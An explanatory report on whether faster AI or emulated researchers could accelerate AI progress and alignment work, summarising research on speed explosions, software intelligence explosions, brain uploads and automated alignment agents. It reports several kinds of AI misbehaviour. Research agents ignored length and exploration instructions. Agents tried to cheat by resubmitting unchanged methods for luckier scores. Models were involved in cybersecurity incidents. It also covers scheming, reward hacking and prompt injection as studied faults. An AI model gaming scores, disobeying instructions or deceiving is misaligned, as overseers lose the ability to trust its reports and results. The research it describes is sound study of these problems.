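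Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that most existing data come from software-engineering tests, which may not show how much AI helps in practice. They recommend that companies record how researchers spend their time, what share of the research budget goes to computing, and how much AI speeds up safety work compared with other work. Asking employees how much faster they work would be cheaper. However, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, the AI-testing nonprofit METR cites evidence that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

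### Could agents answer a research question alone?

AI agents have beaten human experts at some parts of AI research, such as speeding up the training of a model the size of GPT-2. A program can score every attempt at that kind of task, so the agent can always check whether it is improving. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. The questions came from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent got each paper's central question and tried to write a publishable paper of its own. The original authors then graded the result as they would grade a conference submission.

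Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed research directions close to those the human authors had taken. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

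The logs show that the agents tested their main ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, then treated the failures as findings. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get regular criticism from AI reviewers. These reviewers raised many of the same problems that the human authors later did, and in dozens of rounds the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their text. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

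Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading AI-written work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

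Lack of time does not explain these failures. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They stopped with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent. If both the agents and their experiments had run 50 times faster, the agents would probably have produced the same two rejected papers within three hours.

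## Could faster minds build still faster minds?

A research team that runs at 50x could spend some of its time designing faster computers. If it then moved to those computers, it would think faster still and could design the next ones sooner. Philosophers call this argument the speed explosion. If it is right, a 50x speed-up would be only a stage on the way to much higher speeds.

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to an internet mailing list, gave the argument in a few lines. Computer power doubles every two years. Once the designers are programs with human ability, running on the newest computers, it doubles every two subjective years. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

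2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The tenth doubling would take 34 hours, and after four years computer power would be infinite.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already reached a similar result by adding researchers instead of speeding them up. His model has two equations:

growth of the research community per year = spending × computing power per dollar

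growth rate of computing power per dollar = 0.173 × size of the research community

The research community includes people and machines, and its size starts at 1. At that size, computing power per dollar doubles every four years. Spending buys machine researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same spending buys more of them the next year. If a year's spending could at first buy machines equal to a tenth of the community, the community's size and computing power per dollar would both reach infinity after about 11 years. This would take 4.6 years with ten times the spending and 21.5 years with a tenth of the spending.

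Solomonoff assumed that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. A parallelization penalty would delay the infinity without removing it. With λ = 0.4, it would arrive after about 21 years instead of 11. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped applying. He was least sure that computing would keep getting cheaper, because each past improvement had needed radically new technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

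### Waiting for the factory

Neither version allows any time for building the new computers. Suppose each doubling takes 18 months of design at human speed and six months of manufacturing, and faster thinking shortens only the design.

| Doubling | Design | Manufacturing | Total time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| 2nd | 9 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 3rd | 4.5 months | 6 months | 4.1 years |
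| 5th | 5 weeks | 6 months | 5.4 years |
| 10th | 1 day | 6 months | 8 years |

Growth settles at one doubling every six months, four times the original pace. This is the limit under Amdahl's law for a two-year cycle that is three-quarters thinking. Computers would still become a million times more powerful in 13 years, instead of the 40 years that 20 doublings would take at the original pace.

Fast engineers would presumably work on speeding up the factory too. If they cut manufacturing time by a tenth in every round, all the rounds would take eight years in total, and the series would again end in infinity. But they would have to keep finding such cuts forever. An advanced chip now spends roughly three months in the factory and goes through many hundreds of steps in order. Some of those steps involve chemistry and heating that take time however fast the engineers think.

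The four-year series also assumes that every doubling takes the same two subjective years. Hanson (1996) replied that this assumption needed a more detailed argument, and that computer power is not the same as intelligence. Another subscriber answered that speed alone is enough once computers are about as intelligent as people. That is a fair answer to the point about intelligence, because the series doesn't require the designers to become cleverer, but it doesn't show that each doubling takes the same amount of thought.

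Leitl (1996) denied that computer power was still doubling every two years, partly because memory was hardly getting any faster. He was wrong that growth was nearly over, but memory has lagged behind. Memory bandwidth, which limits the speed of language models, doubles only about every three years. A series that starts with a three-year doubling ends after six years, instead of the four years it takes when the first doubling takes two.

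Hanson had also pointed out that the task might get harder so quickly that smarter minds would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, later proposed that each side state the returns it expected from investing in better minds, so that historical evidence could count against its claim. If the first doubling of the designers' speed takes two years and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 years, and the total never exceeds eight years, however many follow. If each takes three times as much thought, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows down. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much thought as the one before, because the designers work twice as fast after each doubling.

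### Improving software instead of chips

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson apply the same test to AI software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. A company can run improved software on the chips it already has, without waiting for a factory. Eth and Davidson imagine that AI systems can do all the research needed to improve AI, while the number of chips stays the same.

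A company in this position would start with many AI researchers, because the chips used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months. They guess that the extra researchers might cut the doubling time to a month or two, though the gain would be smaller if the first such systems were thousands of times slower than an expert.

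What happens next depends on a number they call r, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. After each doubling of software, the same chips can do twice as much research. If r is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice as much work as the last, so it comes sooner. If r is below 1, it needs more than twice as much and takes longer. In general:

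length of each doubling = length of the previous one × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Time to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2x | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35x | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82x | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 0.71x | 3.3 months |
| No diminishing returns | 0.5x | 2 months |

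The bottom row is Yudkowsky's series with a first doubling that takes one month instead of two years. Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. If r is 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months before progress slowed.

Eth and Davidson take most of their evidence from Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other software, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best way to use limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures exclude new abilities and most improvements developers make to a model after its main training. Eth and Davidson think including either could as much as double r, and they estimate that r is roughly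 1 to 4 for AI software as a whole.

They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the past gains came while researchers were getting more chips every year. These adjustments are judgements, and they change the answer about as much as the data do. Across the remaining range, the time software takes to improve a thousandfold runs from 85 years down to a little over three months.

For computer chips, Davidson has estimated that r is between 5 and 7, though Eth and Davidson think this may be too high. At those values, each doubling needs only 10 to 15 per cent more work than the last, and Yudkowsky's series would end after about four and a half years instead of four. For the original speed explosion, diminishing returns are therefore a much smaller problem than chip manufacturing, but for software they are the larger problem.

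### Can software keep improving on the same chips?

Eth and Davidson argue that better software can offset a shortage of chips for experiments by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers learned to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that size. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

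Predicting how well a known method will work at a larger scale is easier than finding a new method that works only at that scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from text. It found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. If the best new algorithms always need more computing power, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use. But researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models only because they expected to have more chips. In that case, they could look for methods that suit the chips they have once the supply stops growing.

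Training the most capable systems can also take months, and during that time the new system can't help design the next one. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the training. If training became 30 times more efficient, developers could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion without preventing it.

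This solution needs very large efficiency gains. If developers kept dividing the gains in the same way, they would need four rounds before a training run took less than a day, and training would by then be 810,000 times more efficient. Developers could get there with smaller gains by putting more of each one into speed, but each new model would be less of an improvement. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could also slow the process.

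### Why Hanson expects a slower start

Some readers of *The Age of Em* told Hanson that emulations would be obsolete almost as soon as they existed. They imagined a million of the best AI researchers, copied as emulations and running at a million times human speed. They calculated that these researchers would advance AI a hundred billion times faster than the field was then moving, doing three centuries of work in a tenth of a second.

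Hanson's main objection is cost. If cost rises in proportion to speed, a million emulations at a million times human speed cost as much as a trillion at human speed. The economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could spend that much on AI research, which would leave time for a whole era of emulations first.

He also argues that adding researchers brings diminishing returns. In the cases people have measured, research progress seems to grow roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. That doesn't slow the imagined team nearly enough. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and at that rate three centuries of research would take about eight hours.

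Hanson's other reason to doubt the calculation is that most innovation doesn't come from formal research, and that advances in one area depend on advances in others. If so, AI research can't get far ahead of the rest of the economy. He points out that countries that spend more on research don't seem to grow much faster. This is weak evidence. Countries can copy one another's discoveries, so a country's growth rate is a poor measure of how much its own research is worth.

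Even if Hanson is right, the change could look sudden to people outside. He imagined emulations arriving when AI was halfway to human level, with about ten doublings of the economy left before it got there. If the emulation economy doubled every month, that would take ten months. He calls this a long time because the emulations would live through at least ten subjective centuries. He expected AI research to need two to four centuries at its past pace, and progress since then has been much faster. His points about cost and diminishing returns don't depend on that forecast.

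The cost objection is weaker against Eth and Davidson, because a company that has just trained a model already has the chips to run many copies. Hanson, Yudkowsky, Solomonoff, and Eth and Davidson all agree that better minds would bring faster progress, but they disagree about how much else has to improve at the same time. In Yudkowsky's series, only computers have to improve. Solomonoff's argument also requires someone to keep spending money on machines. Eth and Davidson think software might be able to improve by itself, while Hanson thinks nearly the whole economy has to advance together.

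### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues use data from real AI companies to ask whether progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI

Progress accelerates by itself if the result is greater than 1. They set the return to research, which plays the same role as Eth and Davidson's r, at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. For progress to keep accelerating, those points must at least double the amount of research done, or increase it by about 15 per cent per point.

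Little direct evidence exists on how much each point adds. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

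Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey they cite reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Time saved on human tasks also tends to overstate the gain in research, because research needs chips as well as people.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough to pass it. But research effort may now be more than tripling, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

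Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably still too weak but is getting stronger. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them describe their calculation as very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic has compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a project. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

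The calculation also leaves out money. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, and companies use both to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of feedback to be slower than AI research that improves AI directly, but individual companies already benefit from it.

Even if progress began to accelerate by itself, the acceleration might not last. Suppose an AI system depends on two processes that each use half of its computing power, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, the whole system could become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think AI will help most with work that a program can check quickly, such as making a model run faster, and less with work that takes a lot of resources to check, such as designing a new kind of model.

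AI systems could also become much better at improving their own algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near future than faster progress in everything AI can do. AI might then quickly solve long-standing problems in mathematics, and computational chemistry might produce new materials, while research that is harder to check or depends more on the outside world continued at about its present pace.

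## Could accelerated researchers solve AI alignment in time?

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. It matters most for systems far more capable than people, which could pursue some other goal and resist correction.

Alignment is the usual test case for faster minds. It may need decades of thought, but most of its experiments run on computers, as in other AI research. It also has a deadline, because a solution would help little after somebody had built a dangerous system without one. If the problem needed 50 years of thought and powerful AI were five years away, minds running at 10 times normal speed would finish just in time, provided nothing else slowed them down.

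### A plan to upload the researchers

One way to get faster researchers would be to copy the brains of people who already work on alignment. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) gave a ten-minute talk on how to do this, then discussed the plan with Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, who had also studied emulation, in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023). The host, who writes as jacobjacob, said that a good outcome seems to require either slower AI progress or more productive alignment researchers, and that with uploading one could "simply" run the researchers faster. The host added that an upload might also be easier to trust than a language model, because it would start out as a person.

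davidad called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Technicians would swell the brain tissue elevenfold in each direction, until it filled 1.9 cubic metres and light microscopes could make out the synapses. Scanning it in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. (The earlier figure of 16,000 microscopes for a one-year scan assumes instruments several hundred times faster.) X-rays from particle accelerators could do the job for about $3 billion, but they would reveal little about which proteins sit in each membrane. davidad was about 70 per cent confident that identifying those proteins would be a serious obstacle.

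In the comments on the discussion, davidad said he is not pursuing uploading. He thought every method he knew of would probably produce uploads that could not learn or form memories. He doubted that fast uploads would save the world even if somebody solved that problem.

### Would a hundred years be enough?

Other commenters disagreed about whether such researchers could solve alignment. One thought that a community of alignment researchers with ordinary human abilities could probably do it in a hundred years, if the problem has a solution. Another guessed that the same people would settle on a "plausible-sounding non-solution" and kill everyone at the end. A hundred subjective years would take two calendar years at a 50x speedup, or twenty at the 5x that today's chips might allow.

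The optimistic case assumes that alignment can be solved, which nobody has shown. If people can't reliably control a mind much more capable than their own, a century of work could at best produce a convincing argument against building one.

The two also disagreed about whether ordinary human ability is enough. The sceptic put more hope in upgrading the uploads, which he expected to work, though it would not be trivial. The optimist replied that fast researchers could do anything today's researchers could, including working out the upgrades. This is a good reply, but somebody would still have to judge whether an upgraded mind wanted what the original person had wanted, which is also an alignment problem.

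The hardest premise to defend is that the researchers could tell a real solution from a false one. A third commenter asked whether the sceptic could already see that most approaches would fail, and if so, why the researchers wouldn't see it too, given a century. The commenter also asked whether a different team would do better, such as the most careful tenth of today's researchers, or copies of Yudkowsky alone. Choosing careful people might help, but copies of Yudkowsky would all share his blind spots.

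A false solution also does harm only if someone acts on it. If the researchers reported after a hundred years that they had failed, everyone else might agree to wait. Another commenter doubted that anyone would listen, arguing that not building such systems is already a completely effective safety strategy, and saw no chance of everyone adopting it. If that is right, a report of "we don't know yet" from the uploads would not be enough to make others wait, and the pressure to accept the best available idea would be strong.

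### When more time does not help

A simple model shows why recognising mistakes matters so much. Suppose a team thinks of one possible solution after another and stops at the first that passes its checks. A share p of the ideas are right, and all of those pass. A share b of the wrong ideas also pass. Then:

chance that the accepted idea is right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × b)

The formula does not include the team's speed. The table assumes that 1 per cent of ideas are right and that each takes a year of thought.

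| Wrong ideas that pass | Chance that the accepted idea is right | Average thinking time | Calendar time at 50x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 9 years | 2 months |
| 1% | 50% | 50 years | 12 months |
| 0.1% | 91% | 91 years | 22 months |

The team with the worst checks finishes first and is nearly always wrong. A fast team could spend its extra years on checking. If a second, independent check catches nine-tenths of the mistakes that the first one missed, the team moves from the top row to the middle one. But if 5 per cent of wrong ideas depend on a mistake that everyone in the team makes, extra checks cannot bring b below 5 per cent, and the chance of being right stays below 17 per cent.

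In some fields, mistakes are easy to recognize once someone finds them. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme that looked secure. Adi Shamir broke it four years later, and other experts could confirm that he had. Cryptographers running at 50 times normal speed might have found the flaw in a month.

Alignment researchers often lack a test as clear as that. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment work has no agreed standard of success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Most nineteenth-century physicists judged wrongly too, believing that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. But alignment researchers can't safely run the decisive experiment,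 which would be to give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to study weaker systems and use artificial tests, then judge how well the results apply to the real case.

Combining results is also difficult. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50 per cent and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent. Now suppose they all rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that if it is false, they would have come out favourably whether or not the system was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9 per cent, more than ninety times higher, even though nobody made a mistake in any single paper.

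Bowkis and colleagues explain how a careful team could go badly wrong, but they don't estimate how often that would happen. They accept that researchers can usually catch misbehaviour in current models, whose reasoning often reveals their intentions. To measure the problem, they suggest testing AI agents on finished projects whose results the agents haven't seen, or asking non-experts to judge work that experts can check. If more time and better methods brought the non-experts' verdicts close to the experts', that would support the optimist in the hundred-year dispute.

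### Would emulations arrive in time?

Human-level AI will probably arrive before the first human brain emulation. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on brain emulation. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain, and the most advanced simulation of a complete worm can move but cannot learn.

Very capable AI could speed up the work of building emulations, but the physical steps would still take 7 to 20 months, and longer if a cautious team tested its method on monkeys before scanning a person. The emulated alignment researchers would therefore start work a year or more after the event they were meant to prepare for. AI systems would have kept improving by then, and would be far cheaper to run than emulations. For the plan to work, developers would have to stop improving AI at about the point where it became good enough to help build emulations.

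Money spent now would probably not shorten that year by much, because capable AI could soon redo most of what people had worked out beforehand. One rough estimate is that an extra $100 million would bring emulations forward by 0.3 months, or nine days. Those days would matter only if the world had halted AI development and the halt collapsed during them. Suppose a halt has the same chance h of collapsing each month, emulations take T months to build, and the money saves Δ months. Then:

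chance that the money makes the difference ≈ e^(−hT) × hΔ

The result is highest when the average halt lasts as long as emulations take to build. With T at 12 and Δ at 0.3, the maximum is 0.9 per cent. With or without the money, a very short halt would collapse before the emulations were ready, and a very long one would last until they were.

The best reply is that a long halt might happen. A year's delay would then do little harm, and emulated researchers would have time to work. But governments would have to maintain the halt everywhere while still allowing the large computers that emulations need.

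Spending on emulation could also rise far above $100 million. If it reached the scale of the hundreds of billions of dollars now going to AI, emulation could arrive much sooner. Davidad's date of 2040 assumed unlimited money.

Some enthusiasts think the science is moving faster than expected. In a mailing-list message titled *The First whole-brain emulation*, Clark (2026) quotes an announcement that a copy of a fly's brain now controls a simulated body. The announcement describes the next step, a mouse, as a question "of scale, not of kind". A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly. The announcement, as Clark quotes it, does not cover whether the copied fly can learn, which a researcher would need to do.

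A late emulation could still be useful if people trusted it more than an AI system. One participant in the uploading discussion argued that people know roughly how human minds work and can usually tell when something is seriously wrong with one. That helps only if the emulation is accurate enough to go wrong in human ways. Engineers can examine and retrain a language model, and by then will have spent years doing so. Another participant feared that researchers would keep adjusting the emulation until it fitted the data, and that the close fit would hide a bad model. The team might then accept a wrong answer that passed every check, which is the same problem alignment researchers face.

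### A century at high speed

Gwern's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* examines acceleration using a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. People inside live a full year while one day passes outside, a 365-fold speed-up. Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for it. Researchers age a year during each stay, and nothing goes in or out until the year ends, so a broken laptop or a missing document can stop a project for months. Nobody outside can tell them that their approach won't work, and members of a group can easily persuade each other to all make the same mistake.

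Gwern thinks an emulation would avoid most of these problems. It doesn't age, and it can communicate with the outside world, although at 365x, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take about six minutes. While it waits, it can switch to another task or slow down to human speed.

A team running at 50x could pause regularly for outside criticism and still average about 35x. Without pauses, it would work through a hundred subjective years in 24 months. If it stopped after every ten of those years to give outside reviewers a calendar month to read its work, it would need about 34 months. The reviewers would have a harder time, because they would have only a month to understand a decade of research.

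Nobody knows how a hundred years of such work would affect a person. Besides growing inflexible, as Hanson expects, the researchers might change their values. Many people change their minds about important things over an ordinary career, and these researchers would spend more than twice that long among a few colleagues while their friends outside aged two years. A project could save each researcher's original state and later ask a fresh copy what it thought of the older one. Starting again from the saved copy would undo any unwelcome change but also erase everything the researcher had learned.

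Faults in the emulation could change people too. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences affect how people feel, learn or remember. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how synapses change might therefore resemble the original person after years on an unfamiliar drug. Such errors could add up the longer it ran.

Leaving those rules out would avoid that drift but would create the memory problem that worried davidad. The upload would resemble the patient H.M., who could not form lasting new memories after brain surgery. Commenters disagreed about how much it could still do. One imagined copying a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad just before the exam, and guessed that the copy would do about as well as the original. Another replied that the medallist had done most of the learning in the months before. A copy of the physicist Edward Witten that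 couldn't learn would know a great deal of string theory, but it couldn't build up the new ideas needed for a groundbreaking paper.

davidad thought the answer might depend on whether people can break hard problems into short pieces, each of which a fresh mind can solve. He was very uncertain whether they can. A copy could also leave notes for the next one, but it would need time to read them, and notes don't carry the skill that comes with years of practice. A hundred years of work by minds that restart every day is closer to 36,500 separate working days than to a century of experience.

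The project would also need people to consent to a scan that destroys the brain. One commenter expected any volunteer to be very unusual and possibly "a dangerous fanatic". Others pointed to astronauts, mountaineers who kept attempting Nanga Parbat after 31 climbers had died there, and people about to die anyway. The first commenter replied that astronauts expect to come home, whereas a volunteer for scanning faces certain death and an uncertain revival, probably with a damaged mind. Volunteers would also have to be good at alignment research, which leaves very few people to choose from.

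Consent given before the scan may not cover what happens to the copy afterwards. The copy might want to stop after ten years, or object to its employer restarting it from a saved state. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI developers should avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. With uploads, these aims could easily conflict. Confining a fast mind, watching its thoughts and resetting it when its values change would all make it safer, but each would seriously wrong a person who had not agreed to it.

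### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems that aren't brain emulations already do some alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that, with little human help, makes models less likely to flatter users or give in to certain jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced agents to work on the harder problem of how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers.

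In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a similar approach on ten known faults.

| Fault | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's mistaken belief |
| Deception | States something it has shown it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
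| Concealed uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies the measure of success but not the user's aim |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer |
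| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly |

For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a fix. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. A separate Claude monitor checked the code. The agent then trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and an evaluator that the agent did not control scored the result.

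Each fault had three to five public tests. The score for one test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the test results with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. Closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests gives 43 per cent, rather than 63. A method that made no improvement on even one of the tests scored zero overall. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were ineligible, and the rules barred agents from using the test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

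The best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

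On deception, Anthropic says that the agents' best methods closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20 per cent on average. The agents' lead is much smaller when their best method is compared with the best human proposal. Anthropic says that it did 20 per cent better, which would mean that one person closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

The conditions also favoured the agents. They tried about 150 methods for each fault and learned from every result, while the people supplied about four ideas per fault and could not revise them. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people should choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods. In a further experiment, agents that started from a human idea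 did no better than agents that chose their own, although both groups of agents had read the same human research.

Faster thinking would have helped these agents only moderately. Five agents that try 150 methods in 48 hours spend at most 1.6 hours on each, and training takes half an hour of that. Even if thinking and checking took no time, the search would go only about three times faster. The agents also started each round with no memory of the last except for a file of notes, much as an upload that couldn't learn would. They still made steady progress, but they could see from a score within hours whether an idea had worked.

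Monitors found agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to hide. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to become harder to spot, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

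Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model try to improve a stronger one, as a plan to align ever more capable systems would require. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 chose its data by repeatedly running the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the result may not hold for behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

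Audits do miss important behaviour. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release tests had not indicated such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for that behaviour, but says the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find before release.

Speed may also help less as the faults become harder to detect. Chen and colleagues expect some to appear only when an AI system has worked on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

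## What dangers would rapid change bring, and could speed also reduce risk?

Alignment is one of several fields in which technology could advance faster than people learn to manage it. If AI sped up research in general, new weapons and means of control might also arrive before anyone had decided how to handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), of the research group Forethought, argue this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years and doubt that human decisions would keep up.

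### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by squeezing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and produces the Hiroshima bomb about three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led them to choose a different and much riskier course.

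The forecast comes from a growth model with two kinds of diminishing returns, a parallelization penalty (λ = 0.75) and ideas that get harder to find as technology advances. For technology to advance ten times faster immediately, research effort must rise 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. To keep up that pace for a decade as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year. That is a further 29-fold increase, for a total of about 620-fold.

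The number of human researchers grows by only about 4 per cent a year. But in MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. This leaves plenty of room for bottlenecks. If experiments and equipment make up 30 per cent of research and don't grow at all, the required increase in research effort rises from 620-fold to about 7,300-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume 10,000-fold to be safe.

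The weak point is how they treat those experiments. Their model has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. With Jones's θ of −1 and the same 30 per cent share, even unlimited thinking would speed up progress only 3.3 times, and a century of progress would take 30 years. If the money saved on thinking could fund more experiments, the limit would be 11 times, which is barely enough.

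MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a version where more and more of the remaining work must be done in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress 13 times faster, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is no longer clear, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

Overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance much faster while drug trials took as long as they do now. This makes the forecast easier to believe but less alarming, since a century of progress made up largely of theorems would bring few new weapons. Even so, a threefold speed-up would already strain institutions considerably.

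### What would not speed up

The danger comes from speeding up some parts of history and not others. If every part ran ten times faster, the same things would happen, only sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare an uneven speedup to letting technology develop at its real pace from 1925 to 2025 while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the time to understand each invention, argue about it and agree on rules.

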